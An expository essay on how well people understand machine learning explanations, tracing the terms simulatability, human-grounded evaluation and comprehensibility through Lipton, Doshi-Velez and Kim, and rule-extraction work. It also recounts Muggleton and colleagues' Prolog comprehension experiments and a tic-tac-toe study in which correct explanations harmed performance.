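# Human-groundedness, simulatability and comprehensibility: how well people understand explanations of machine learning models

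## What the three terms mean and where they come from

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a collection of past examples. The trained model then turns new inputs into outputs, such as a price or a diagnosis. Some models have so few parameters that anyone can read them. Large neural networks have billions, and reading them does not reveal why similar inputs led to different outputs. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, try to solve this problem with explanations, meaning anything a person can study to make sense of a model's behaviour.

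Readers may not understand an explanation even when it describes the model correctly. Several terms refer to how well people understand an explanation, chiefly human-groundedness, simulatability and comprehensibility, and many writers now use them interchangeably. The terms come from different texts and originally applied to different things. Simulatability was a property of a model, comprehensibility was a property of an explanation, and "human-grounded" described an experiment.

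### A loan application and four ways to explain it

Suppose that a bank scores loan applications with this formula:

score = income / 10,000 − debts / 5,000 − number of late payments

The bank approves an application when the score is zero or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 15,000 and three late payments scores 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, so the bank turns her down.

She could get a rule as an explanation: the bank rejects anyone with an income below 60,000, debts of 15,000 or more and at least three late payments. The formula does reject everyone who fits this description, including her and many others. Or she could get a feature attribution, which gives each input (or "feature") a number for its share in the result. Here the shares are the terms of the sum: +4 for income, −3 for debts and −3 for late payments.

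Most models are not sums, and for those someone has to compute the shares. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, describes a simple way of doing it, the EXPLAIN method, which hides one input at a time and records how far the output moves:

contribution of input i = p(y | x) − p(y | x without i)

The first term is the probability that the model assigns to outcome y for the complete application x. The second is the average probability when input i could have any of its possible values, with common values counting for more. A known weakness of this method is that it can assign a contribution of zero to inputs that together decided the case. If a model rejects people who have either heavy debts or many late payments, and an applicant has both, hiding either one changes nothing, so both get a contribution of zero. A second method, IME, avoids this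 by hiding every combination of inputs. That takes 2<sup>a</sup> steps, where a is the number of inputs, so in practice the software uses a sample of the combinations.

A saliency map is the equivalent for images. If the bank fed scanned application forms to an image model, the map would shade the parts of the scan where a change would most affect the output. The applicant might also get a written reason, such as "We declined your application because of repeated late payments." A person, a second model, or the model that made the decision could write it.

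All four can be local, accounting for one decision, or global, describing the model's behaviour in general. Explanations can also be intrinsic or post-hoc. An intrinsic explanation is part of the model's design, as with the bank's formula, while a post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that wasn't built to be explained.

Now suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that also receives postcodes. The network rejects people mainly by postcode, and late payers in this town happen to live near one another. An analyst who does not know this proposes the rule that the network rejects anyone with three or more late payments. On 100 applications, the rule and the network agree 95 times.

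This rule has high fidelity because its outputs closely match the model's. It has low faithfulness because it misdescribes how the network reached those outputs. It has high plausibility because a loan officer would find it a sensible reason to refuse credit. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, define a plausible explanation as one that agrees with human intuition, so an explanation can be plausible without being true of the model.

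Usage varies even here. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, treat fidelity as a narrower form of faithfulness. They point out that this assumes a method that approximates a model better must also reason more like it. That assumption fails in the postcode case, for example. Pinto and Paquette list "high-fidelity" as another name for faithful. The distinction is worth keeping because anyone can measure fidelity by comparing two columns of outputs, while assessing faithfulness requires some access to what happens inside the model.

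### Simulatability: working through a whole model

By 2016, researchers were regularly claiming that one model was more interpretable than another, usually without defining the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that it had no single meaning and tried to separate the meanings in use. He mainly distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which covers whatever else people can learn from a trained model. He calls transparency at the level of the entire model simulatability. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. More concretely, Lipton says that a person given the input and the parameters should be able to "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction" in reasonable time.

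The bank's formula passes easily. It takes two divisions and two subtractions, and most people could do them without paper.

Lipton notes that simulatability has two subtypes, one based on the total size of a model and the other on the length of one computation, because a large model may need only a short computation. His example is the decision tree, a branching series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question until the path ends in an output. A tree of yes-or-no questions that is ten levels deep can contain 1,023 of them, but any one applicant answers only ten. A person can easily follow those ten steps, but no one could hold the whole tree in mind. Which subtype matters depends on what the person wants to do, since ten answers are enough to check one rejection but not to learn much about how the bank treats other people.

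Robnik-Šikonja reports a user study in which Piltaver and colleagues found that the comprehensibility of classification trees depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer a question. This is some evidence that length of computation affects comprehensibility more than total size does, at least for questions that people answer by following paths through the tree.

Lipton doesn't specify how long a "reasonable" time is and concedes that the word is subjective, but he argues that human cognition is limited enough to keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. Even that wide margin excludes many models. A person doing one calculation per second would need more than thirty years to do a billion.

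The same reasoning counts against calling whole families of models interpretable. Linear models (weighted sums, like the bank's formula), rule lists and decision trees had that reputation, and neural networks had the opposite one. Lipton argues that none of the first three is interpretable by nature, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has eleven parameters, and a person with a calculator could work through it in a few minutes. Working through the whole tree of 1,023 questions would be much harder.

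Lipton describes two other kinds of transparency besides simulatability. The first is decomposability, which means that each part of the model, including each input and parameter, has an intuitive explanation. The bank's formula is also decomposable, because people know what a late payment is. If the bank had labelled its inputs A, B and C, an applicant could still have computed her score, so the formula would have been simulatable but not decomposable. Lipton also warns against relying too much on parts that look intuitive. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity, so the weight does not mean what a casual reader would assume.

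Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Someone could understand how a model was trained and still be unable to simulate it, as with a linear model that has a hundred thousand inputs. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

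His definition does not involve explanations. A person has the model itself and an input, and the test is whether they can do the calculation. This leaves almost no room for unfaithfulness, because the person uses the model directly and not a description of it that could be wrong. Pinto and Paquette would dispute this last point. On their account, people understand even a linear regression through an explanation, such as a list of coefficients with their meanings, and that list is separate from the model and may be good or bad. This seems right whenever the bank publishes only the three largest of its thirty weights, but the distinction hardly matters when the whole formula is on the page and is as short as the one above.

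Lipton asks anyone who claims post-hoc interpretability to name an objective and show evidence of meeting it, but he does not say what the evidence should look like. He sorts post-hoc methods into written explanations, visualisations, local explanations such as saliency maps, and explanation by example (this tumour looks like those tumours). None of these has to show how the model works, and he warns that people who tune them to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

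### Human-grounded: a kind of experiment

In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define a system as interpretable to the extent that it can explain itself in terms people can understand. They found that researchers mostly judged this by the rule "you'll know it when you see it". Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that people must somehow understand it. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models (which give most inputs a weight of zero), and then competed to build the best model in that class. Neither approach establishes whether all the models in such a class are equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.

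Their remedy is a taxonomy of evaluations with three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing the real task. If the bank wants explanations that help its loan officers catch wrongful rejections, it gives officers real files with and without the explanations and counts how many wrongful rejections they catch each way. A shortened version of the task with the same experts also qualifies. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a comparison with how much explanations written by other people help with the task. This level gives the strongest evidence of success, but it is expensive because experts are scarce and their time costs money.

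Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing a simplified task. The task should keep the essence of the application it replaces, but the subjects can be members of the public, which allows for more subjects at a lower cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level of evaluation for general questions about the quality of explanations, such as which kinds people understand best under severe time pressure.

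Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and instead scores an explanation by a proxy, such as the number of rules it contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. A researcher who shortens a rule list and claims a gain in interpretability is assuming that people understand shorter lists better, which an earlier experiment needs to have shown.

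For the human-grounded level they give three example tasks, and the loan formula can illustrate each.

In binary forced choice, people see two explanations of the same rejection and pick the better one. In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. For example, someone who has studied the bank's formula might get an applicant with an income of 50,000, debts of 10,000 and two late payments. The score is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so the right answer is "approved", even if the applicant later fails to repay, because the test is about the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, people get an explanation, an input and an output, and have to find a change to the input that would produce a different output. For the applicant who scored −2, cutting her late payments from three to one or her debts to 5,000 would work.

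The tasks measure different things. Pinto and Paquette observe that forced choice comes close to measuring plausibility, not really understanding, since people can pick the explanation that matches their intuitions. In the postcode case, people might well choose the false rule about late payments. An explanation that is only plausible is less likely to succeed in forward simulation.

A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a document collection into groups of related words. In 2009, Chang and colleagues tested such models by adding a word that didn't belong to a group and asking people to find it. Doshi-Velez and Kim count this earlier experiment as a form of forward simulation, because people have to tell the model's real output from a corrupted one.

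Doshi-Velez and Kim also considered what makes an explanation hard, borrowing the psychological idea of cognitive chunks. People organise single pieces of information into larger units, and experience determines which units they have. To a loan officer, "debt-to-income ratio" is one familiar item, while an applicant who has never met the phrase must deal with two numbers and a division. Doshi-Velez and Kim define chunks as the basic units of an explanation. They suggest that difficulty may depend on what the chunks are (raw inputs, derived concepts or typical examples), how many there are, whether larger ones build on smaller ones, how they combine, and how the explanation handles uncertainty. They also consider the reader's available time and expertise. These were hypotheses for others to test, but they give a reason to doubt that a bare count of rules or features is a good proxy for difficulty,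 since a single typical example can carry far more information than a single feature.

The taxonomy does not settle which simplifications preserve the essence of a real task, a hard problem that its inventors list as open. If a member of the public can predict a toy loan model's output, that shows something about the explanation, but not that it would help a loan officer who has many files to get through quickly.

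In their paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim use the adjective "human-grounded" for evaluations, metrics and experiments, but never for explanations. Using the noun "human-groundedness" for a quality that explanations have to some degree therefore applies the name of a type of evaluation to the explanations being evaluated.

### Comprehensibility: one property in a list

Comprehensibility is the oldest of the three terms. In the 1980s, Ryszard Michalski and Donald Michie demanded that people be able to understand what a learning program had learned. In the 1990s, the word entered lists of criteria through research on rule extraction, which tries to turn a trained neural network into a set of if-then rules. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, for example, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and builds a decision tree from the answers.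 They had two separate aims for the tree, high fidelity to the network and comprehensibility.

In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published a taxonomy of rule-extraction methods. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews it along with later surveys. The taxonomy classifies methods by the form of their rules, translucency (how much the method uses the network's internal structure), portability across networks, algorithmic complexity and rule quality. Rule quality covers accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define comprehensibility by size, which researchers measure by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. This is a form of functionally-grounded evaluation, a term introduced some two decades after the taxonomy.

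The list that later writers usually cite for comprehensibility comes from Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018), in *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models*, a chapter on methods of the kind that hide inputs and watch the output. Christoph Molnar's online textbook sets the list out in *Properties of Explanations*. It has thirteen items. Four belong to explanation methods: expressive power (the form of explanation that a method can produce), translucency, portability and algorithmic complexity. Their descent from the 1995 taxonomy is plain. The other nine belong to individual explanations:

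- accuracy, or how well the explanation predicts unseen data
- fidelity, or how well it approximates the model's outputs
- consistency, or how similar the explanations are for different models that make similar predictions
- stability, or how similar they are for similar inputs to one model
- comprehensibility, or how well people understand the explanation
- certainty, or whether the explanation reflects the model's own confidence
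- degree of importance, or whether it shows which of its parts mattered most
- novelty, or whether it reveals that an input lies far from the training data
- representativeness, or how many cases it covers

A list of this kind implies that an explanation can do well on one item and badly on another. Accuracy and fidelity are the clearest example. If the bank's network is often wrong about who will repay, a rule that copies it perfectly has high fidelity and low accuracy, but only fidelity matters for explaining the network. Robnik-Šikonja writes in his own article of the same year that the correctness of an explanation is independent of the correctness of the prediction, though he adds that in experiments more accurate models have tended to allow better explanations. An explanation can also have high fidelity and low comprehensibility. For example, a list of 5,000 rules might reproduce every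 decision the network makes but be too long for anyone to understand.

Comprehensibility, unlike the other properties on the list, depends on who reads the explanation. An analyst can compute fidelity or stability from the model and the explanation alone. *Properties of Explanations* describes comprehensibility as difficult to define and measure but extremely important to get right, and gives two ways to measure it. One is the size of the explanation, such as the number of rules or non-zero weights, a measure also used in the 1990s. The other is to test how well people can predict the model's behaviour from the explanation. This second test is the same as forward simulation, so the separate vocabularies begin to overlap here.

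### Three names for one concern

In their survey, Luo and colleagues call an explanation comprehensible if its end-user can understand it, and they repeat both measures, size and prediction. They then connect comprehensibility to Lipton's transparency. They write that one way for a model to be transparent is for a person to be able to simulate it mentally, and that more transparent models are also more comprehensible. Comprehensibility therefore now covers a property of explanations, a test with human subjects and a property of whole models. Pinto and Paquette prefer the word intelligibility, give comprehensibility as a synonym, and propose to measure it with Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulation tasks.

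In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) treat the three terms as names for the same concern, which is how understandable an explanation is. They cite Doshi-Velez and Kim for human-groundedness, Lipton for simulatability, and Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec for comprehensibility. Their essay is about faithfulness, and its limitations section acknowledges that understandability must also be considered. They leave it aside because they consider it orthogonal to faithfulness, meaning that the two are separate dimensions.

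The statement is fair as a guide to the literature. All three sources address whether people can follow what a model does, and a reader who searched for only one of the terms would miss much of the relevant work. But it is a passing remark with no supporting argument, and "orthogonal" suits some of the three terms better than others. It suits comprehensibility, which is listed separately from fidelity, but is a poor fit for Lipton's simulatability, because a person who has correctly worked through the whole model cannot have received an unfaithful account of it.

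Simulation tests with an explanation fall somewhere between. Pinto and Paquette hold that intelligibility and faithfulness are independent criteria, but they also argue that forward simulation measures both at once, because people need an explanation that is true of the model, and need to understand it, to predict the model correctly. The postcode example suggests that people need an explanation with fidelity, and need faithfulness only so far as the two go together, since someone who learned the false rule about late payments would still predict the network correctly 95 times in 100. Either way, a low score is ambiguous, because people may have misunderstood a good explanation or fully understood a bad one.

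A high score may show only that a person can run the model, which is less than most people mean by understanding it. Pinto and Paquette built a questionnaire around a neural network that detects when students are gaming teaching software, or exploiting it to get through exercises without learning. Participants see a student's actions as a grid of blue and white cells, with the features labelled v01 to v24, and compare it with the patterns that the network has learned. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that participants could succeed by matching patterns without knowing what the network is for. In Lipton's terms, such a model would be simulatable without being decomposable.

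Chen, Subhash and colleagues, in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, criticize papers in this field for using the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Both problems appear in the material above. In the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, consistency means that the extracted rules make similar predictions when the same network is retrained, while in the 2018 list it compares explanations across different models. The meaning of simulatability has changed even more. In most later work, it means how well people can predict a model's outputs after seeing an explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, although the term "simulatability" comes from Lipton. Under that usage, a network with billions of parameters can score well even though nobody could step through it in a lifetime.

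| Term | Source | What it is a property of | How one would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (original sense) | Lipton | A whole model | The size of the model, or the time a person needs to compute one output from the input and the parameters |
| Simulatability (later sense) | Later writers, following the forward simulation task of Doshi-Velez and Kim | An explanation and its readers together | The share of the model's outputs that people predict correctly, preferably against people who did not see the explanation |
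| Human-grounded | Doshi-Velez and Kim | An evaluation | No measurement: a study has this property if real people do simplified tasks in it |
| Human-groundedness | Madsen and colleagues | An explanation | Scores on tasks such as forward and counterfactual simulation |
| Comprehensibility (rule extraction) | The 1995 taxonomy, in the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues | A set of extracted rules | The number of rules and of conditions per rule |
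| Comprehensibility (general) | Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | An individual explanation, for a given audience | The size of the explanation, or how well people predict the model from it |

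## Logic programs explained to students

In the early 1980s, many AI researchers worked on expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules from human specialists. Getting the rules from the specialists was slow, so some researchers wrote programs that learned rules from past decisions. Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, defined an expert system as a source of both advice and explanation. The learned rules therefore had to be readable, so that people could follow them when the system displayed them to explain its advice.

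In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski (1983) wanted learned descriptions to resemble what a human expert might write after studying the same data, and to be easy for such an expert to interpret. *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986) described a program that learned readable logical rules in three medical domains and matched the accuracy of human experts there.

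Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, listed intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning, beyond making information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper and faster to deliver. In 1988 he turned this aim into three criteria, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarise as follows:

- A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data.
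- A strong learner does this and also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a set of rules.
- An ultra-strong learner does both and also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who studied only the training data.

The bank's neural network would be a weak learner if its predictions of who will repay improved with each year of loan records. A program that printed its lending rules would be a strong learner. It would be ultra-strong if loan officers given the rules judged new applicants better than officers given the old loan records. Michie's ultra-strong criterion therefore requires a control group. If officers could work out the rules from the records by themselves, the program would not meet it, however readable its rules were.

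Muggleton and colleagues knew of no attempt to apply this criterion in the three decades after Michie proposed it. They blame the lack of a way to measure comprehension. Accuracy, by contrast, could be measured by counting errors on held-out examples. By the 1990s, comprehensibility had dropped out of the standard definition of learning. In a typical version, from the teaching notes of Riddle (1998), a program learns if its performance on some class of tasks improves with experience, whether or not people can understand what it has learned.

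Muggleton and colleagues argue that judging methods on accuracy alone ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. They build symbolic systems themselves, and their explanation is probably incomplete, since statistical methods also did well on tasks such as speech recognition, for which nobody knew how to write good rules. But it does show why comprehensibility went unmeasured for so long, even though leading researchers had asked for it.

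### A reading test for programs

To measure comprehensibility, Muggleton and colleagues borrowed the comprehension test that schools give to children. A child reads a short passage and answers questions about it, some of which require an inference, and the share of correct answers is the score. They replaced the passage with a computer program:

C(S, P) = the mean accuracy with which people from population S, after brief study of program P and without further sight of it, can use P to classify new material sampled randomly from its domain

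This makes comprehensibility a number between 0 and 1. It depends on both the program and the population, so the same program could score 0.9 with programmers and 0.5 with everyone else. The test is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. The main difference is that people aren't allowed to look at the program while they answer, so they have to remember it as well as follow it.

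Because "brief study" is vague, Muggleton and colleagues also define inspection time, T(S, P), as the mean time people spend studying the program before they apply it.

A predicate is a named relation, such as father in "father(john, harry)", which states that John is Harry's father. Muggleton and colleagues call a predicate public if everyone in the population already knows it, and private otherwise. A learning system that discovers a useful relation gives it an arbitrary label, such as p1, and readers have to work out what it means. Another measure, predicate recognition or R(S, p), is the proportion of times that people give the correct public name to a relation they have seen only under a private name.

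They use two more quantities to state Michie's criterion. C(S, E) is the accuracy of a population S on new cases after studying a set of examples E. C(S, M(E)) is its accuracy after studying the program that a learning algorithm M produced from E. M is an ultra-strong learner for S if C(S, M(E)) is higher than C(S, E).

In both of these, the right answers come from the true concept behind the examples, not from the learned program, so people who perfectly understood a wrong program would score badly. Muggleton and colleagues accept this and expect a benefit only when the machine has learned effectively. In forward simulation, by contrast, a person who correctly predicts a model's mistake earns a point.

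### Grandparents by hand

Muggleton and colleagues work in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which the examples, the background knowledge and the learned model are all statements in logic. They write them in Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. For their first experiment they used a family tree of seventeen people, with facts such as "mother(matilda, alice)". One of the programs that students had to understand defined a relation called p with four rules. The first rule was this:

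```
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and". The rule therefore reads: X stands in relation p to Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the father of Y. The other three rules have the same form and cover the remaining combinations of father and mother:

| Rule | X is Z's | Z is Y's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | father | father |
| 2 | father | mother |
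| 3 | mother | mother |
| 4 | mother | father |

Suppose the question is whether p(matilda, ted) is true. The first two rules require Matilda to be somebody's father, and no fact lists her as one. The third requires her to be the mother of Ted's mother. The facts include mother(matilda, alice) and mother(alice, ted), so the answer is yes.

Showing that something is false takes longer. To reject p(matilda, bob), for example, a reader has to check all four rules. The first two fail as before. Matilda's children are Alice and John, so the third rule needs one of them to be Bob's mother and the fourth needs one to be his father. Bob is Ted's son, and neither Alice nor John is his parent, so the answer is no.

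Most people will have noticed by now that p means "grandparent", and they can answer further questions by glancing at the tree. With an extra predicate, p1, the same relation takes only three rules. Two of them define p1: X stands in relation p1 to Y if X is Y's father, or if X is Y's mother. In other words, p1 means "parent". The remaining rule defines a grandparent as a parent of a parent:

```
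p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
```

For p(matilda, ted), the reader checks that Matilda is a parent of Alice and that Alice is a parent of Ted. Predicate invention means that a learning system adds a predicate, like p1, that was not in its background knowledge.

The invented predicate shortens this program from 36 symbols to 21. Muggleton and colleagues use this count as their measure of textual complexity, and it includes every occurrence of a predicate, function symbol or variable. Each of the four rules in the first version has three predicates and six variables. The invented predicate shortens the great-grandparent program much more, from eight rules and 96 symbols to three rules and 24 symbols. It does not shorten the grandfather program, which has two rules and 18 symbols without p1 and 21 symbols with it.

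### Experiment 1: names matter more than length

In a pilot study, 13 of 16 computer science students at Imperial College London answered every question correctly, which showed that the questions were fair. About a third of the students made notes, and some of these showed that they had worked out names for the predicates before answering, although nobody had told them to.

The main experiment took place in 2016 with cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in Prolog. Of the 87 who began, three did not finish and six answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions, which left 78 for the analysis. All students worked through four relations in the same order: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. They answered seven questions about each relation, five on whether it held between two individuals and two on which individuals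 would make it true. They also had to suggest a meaningful name for p.

Muggleton and colleagues varied three things. Some students saw the familiar words and names, while others saw q1 for father, q2 for mother and two-letter codes for the people. Some had to name the relation before answering the questions, and others afterwards. Every student saw two of the four programs with the invented predicate and the other two without it.

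Familiar words helped students, but having to name the relation first did not, and the invented predicate made no general difference. The predicate appeared to help only with great-grandparents, where it shortens the program most, and only among students who saw the codes and did the naming last. That result was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

The clearest difference was between students who named the relation correctly and those who did not. The table gives their mean scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets. The symbol counts are the complexity measure calculated for the versions with familiar words.

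| Relation | Symbols without / with p1 | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 / 21 | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 36 / 21 | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 96 / 24 | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 30 / 27 | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

For all four relations, students who named the relation correctly answered the questions significantly better than those who named it wrongly (p < 0.001). This fits the idea that people understand a program by matching it to a concept they already have, and then no longer need to work through it step by step. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that the causation may go the other way, since students who were better at answering the questions may also have been better at recognising the relation.

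Students who gave the wrong name for a relation still answered about five out of seven questions correctly on the first three relations. Some had nearly the right concept, such as "grandfather" for grandparent. Others were presumably applying the rules mechanically, which doesn't require knowing what the rules describe. Ancestor is different because its definition is recursive: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of an ancestor of Y. Applying this definition mechanically means using the same rule several times, and students without the right name did much worse.

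A program's length was a poor guide to its difficulty. Weighting the groups in the table by size gives a mean score of about 6.2 for great-grandparent, the longest program, and about 4.2 for ancestor, which is less than a third as long when neither has the invented predicate. The fixed order of the relations complicates this comparison, since students had practised on two very similar relations before they reached great-grandparent. But ancestor came last, after the most practice, and still had the lowest scores. Fatigue might explain some of the drop, but is unlikely to explain all of a difference of two questions out of seven.

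Students who took longer tended to score lower (r = −0.38). Muggleton and colleagues had hoped that time could serve as an easily measured proxy for failure to understand. But time accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores, so it would be a weak proxy for any one student's understanding.

The definition of comprehensibility requires people to use a program "without further sight" of it, but these students could consult the program while answering. They first saw the facts, the tree and the program on one page, and the next page showed all of it again with the first question. The seven questions were also fixed rather than sampled at random from the domain, as the definition requires. The experiment therefore measured how well students could use a program in front of them, which is easier than remembering it and closer to Lipton's original simulatability.

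### Experiment 2: the same relation disguised as chemistry

To test Michie's ultra-strong criterion, Muggleton and colleagues needed a concept that people could not easily learn from examples. They disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry, turning the family facts into observations about unfamiliar substances and changing "grandparent" to "exothermic". Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learned the four rules from positive and negative examples.

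The participants were 43 cognitive science students at Osnabrück with a good background in Prolog and logic. Of these, 22 saw the examples and tried to find the rule themselves, then took a seven-question test like the one in experiment 1. They then saw Metagol's rules and took an equivalent test. The other 21 did an unrelated task instead, to match the first group's time and effort, before seeing the rules and taking the test.

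Only one student in the first group found the correct rules. Twelve others wrote rules that were wrong, often because they were too narrow or too broad, and nine wrote none. Muggleton and colleagues left the successful student out of the comparison of scores, which leaves these means:

| Group | After the examples only | After Metagol's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
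| Saw the rules immediately (21 students) | no test | 4.33 |

The improvement from 1.76 to 5.24 was significant (p < 0.001), and the two groups did not differ significantly once both had seen the rules. Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. Excluding the successful student made little difference, since including that student would raise the unaided mean only to 2.0.

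The unaided average of 1.76 is oddly low, however. If five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, as in experiment 1, a student who guessed on those and got the other two wrong would average 2.5. The unaided students were probably choosing "don't know" or giving up, so part of the gain may be a greater willingness to answer. Students who went straight to the rules still scored above 2.5, but measured from that baseline the benefit is closer to two questions than to three and a half.

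It is also unclear how hard the concept was to learn from the examples. The whole experiment took about 20 minutes, during a lecture. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some relations are hard for people to acquire but easy to understand once someone states them. This seems plausible, but the experiment shows only that most students did not find the rule in a few minutes, and some may not have tried very hard.

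These students could read Prolog with little trouble, which most people can't do at all. When they published, Muggleton and colleagues were already running a version of the experiment in ordinary language with people who had no background in logic or programming. The domain was also tiny, with four short rules and no exceptions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a much harder test of Michie's criterion, checking whether scientists taught by an AI system can then solve problems or design experiments they couldn't before. Work with chess grandmasters has come closer to this test than any work with family trees.

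Metagol's rules are themselves the model, so a student who applies them wrongly must have misunderstood them. In most tests of explanations, a low score could instead mean that the explanation misrepresents the model. The same would be true here if the rules were extracted from a neural network, and C(S, P) would no longer measure comprehension alone.

### A correct explanation that made people worse

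If faithfulness is guaranteed, one might expect an explanation to be useless at worst. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found otherwise. They define the explanatory effect of a learned program as a difference in accuracy:

explanatory effect = C<sub>ex</sub>(D, H, M(E)) − C(D, H, E)

Here D is the correct definition of the concept and H is a group of people. The first term is their accuracy on new cases after they study an explanation based on the learned program M(E), and the second is their accuracy after they study only the examples E. An explanation is beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative. "Harmful" here means only that people did worse than they would have without the explanation, whether or not anything in it was false.

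The task was noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A learning system called MIPlain worked out how the first player, X, can win in one, two or three moves. Its program uses the idea of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In words, the rules are:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
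- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you have no pairs but can apply the rule for winning in two.

Explanations had no consistent effect in trials with Imperial College undergraduates, pupils at a German middle school and workers from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults already knew the game too well to improve and that the children received too much information.

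They therefore disguised the game, as Muggleton and colleagues had disguised the family tree. In the Island Game, players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and each territory holds one or more resources. A player wins by claiming a whole island or three instances of one resource. The islands correspond to the rows of the original game, and the resources to its columns and diagonals, but few people would notice.

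Ninety Mechanical Turk workers took part. Ai and colleagues analysed only the 58 whose first scores were close to the average, 29 in each group, to leave out people who were already very good or who struggled with the interface. Everyone answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions, and then answered rotated or flipped versions of the same 15 questions. During training, they chose between two moves and found out which was right. The aided group also saw text and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, that showed why.

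For positions winnable in one move, the explanations made no difference. When winning took two moves, the aided group did better than the unaided group (p = 0.028). When it took three, the groups performed similarly at first, but the aided group got worse after reading the explanations (p = 0.005), even though the rule they read was correct.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window, an explanation being useful only if it stays within two bounds. The first concerns learning the rule. They treat a learner as someone searching through all the rules that could be written with the available ingredients, so the size of that space measures the difficulty. If people can take in at most n rules, the largest space they can manage is

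B = m<sup>n</sup> × p<sup>(1+j)n</sup>

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p the number of predicates and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. MIPlain had four templates, two relevant predicates and at most two conditions, so each additional rule multiplies the space by 4 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 32. Two rules give about a thousand possibilities and four give about a million. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules when written out in full, which gives some 34 billion. Beyond the bound, Ai and colleagues predict harm.

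The other bound concerns the mental effort of using the rule. They estimate it by adding up the symbols in every step of the program's execution. A board of nine squares counts as 10, for example, and finding one legal move on it counts as 34. They then compare this total with the one for solving the problem using only the basic rules of the game. If the learned program takes no less effort, they predict no benefit. This fits the one-move positions, where "complete a line" saves no work because a player who knows the game would look for that anyway. In the two-move positions, counting pairs replaces thinking through the opponent's replies.

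The window fits all three results partly because Ai and colleagues set one of its bounds, the number of rules people could take in, after seeing the data. This number wasn't known in advance, so they estimated it from participants' written accounts of their strategies. Their estimate was about two rules for the Mechanical Turk workers and four for a group of students. A fairer test would estimate the limit from one game and use it to predict the results of another.

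Those written accounts provide some independent support, because no one in any group described the strategy for winning in three moves well. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to people learning only part of that strategy. Someone who remembered that a good move makes one pair, but not what has to follow, would choose moves that threaten a line but gain nothing once the opponent blocks. A person without the explanation might at least have tried to think ahead.

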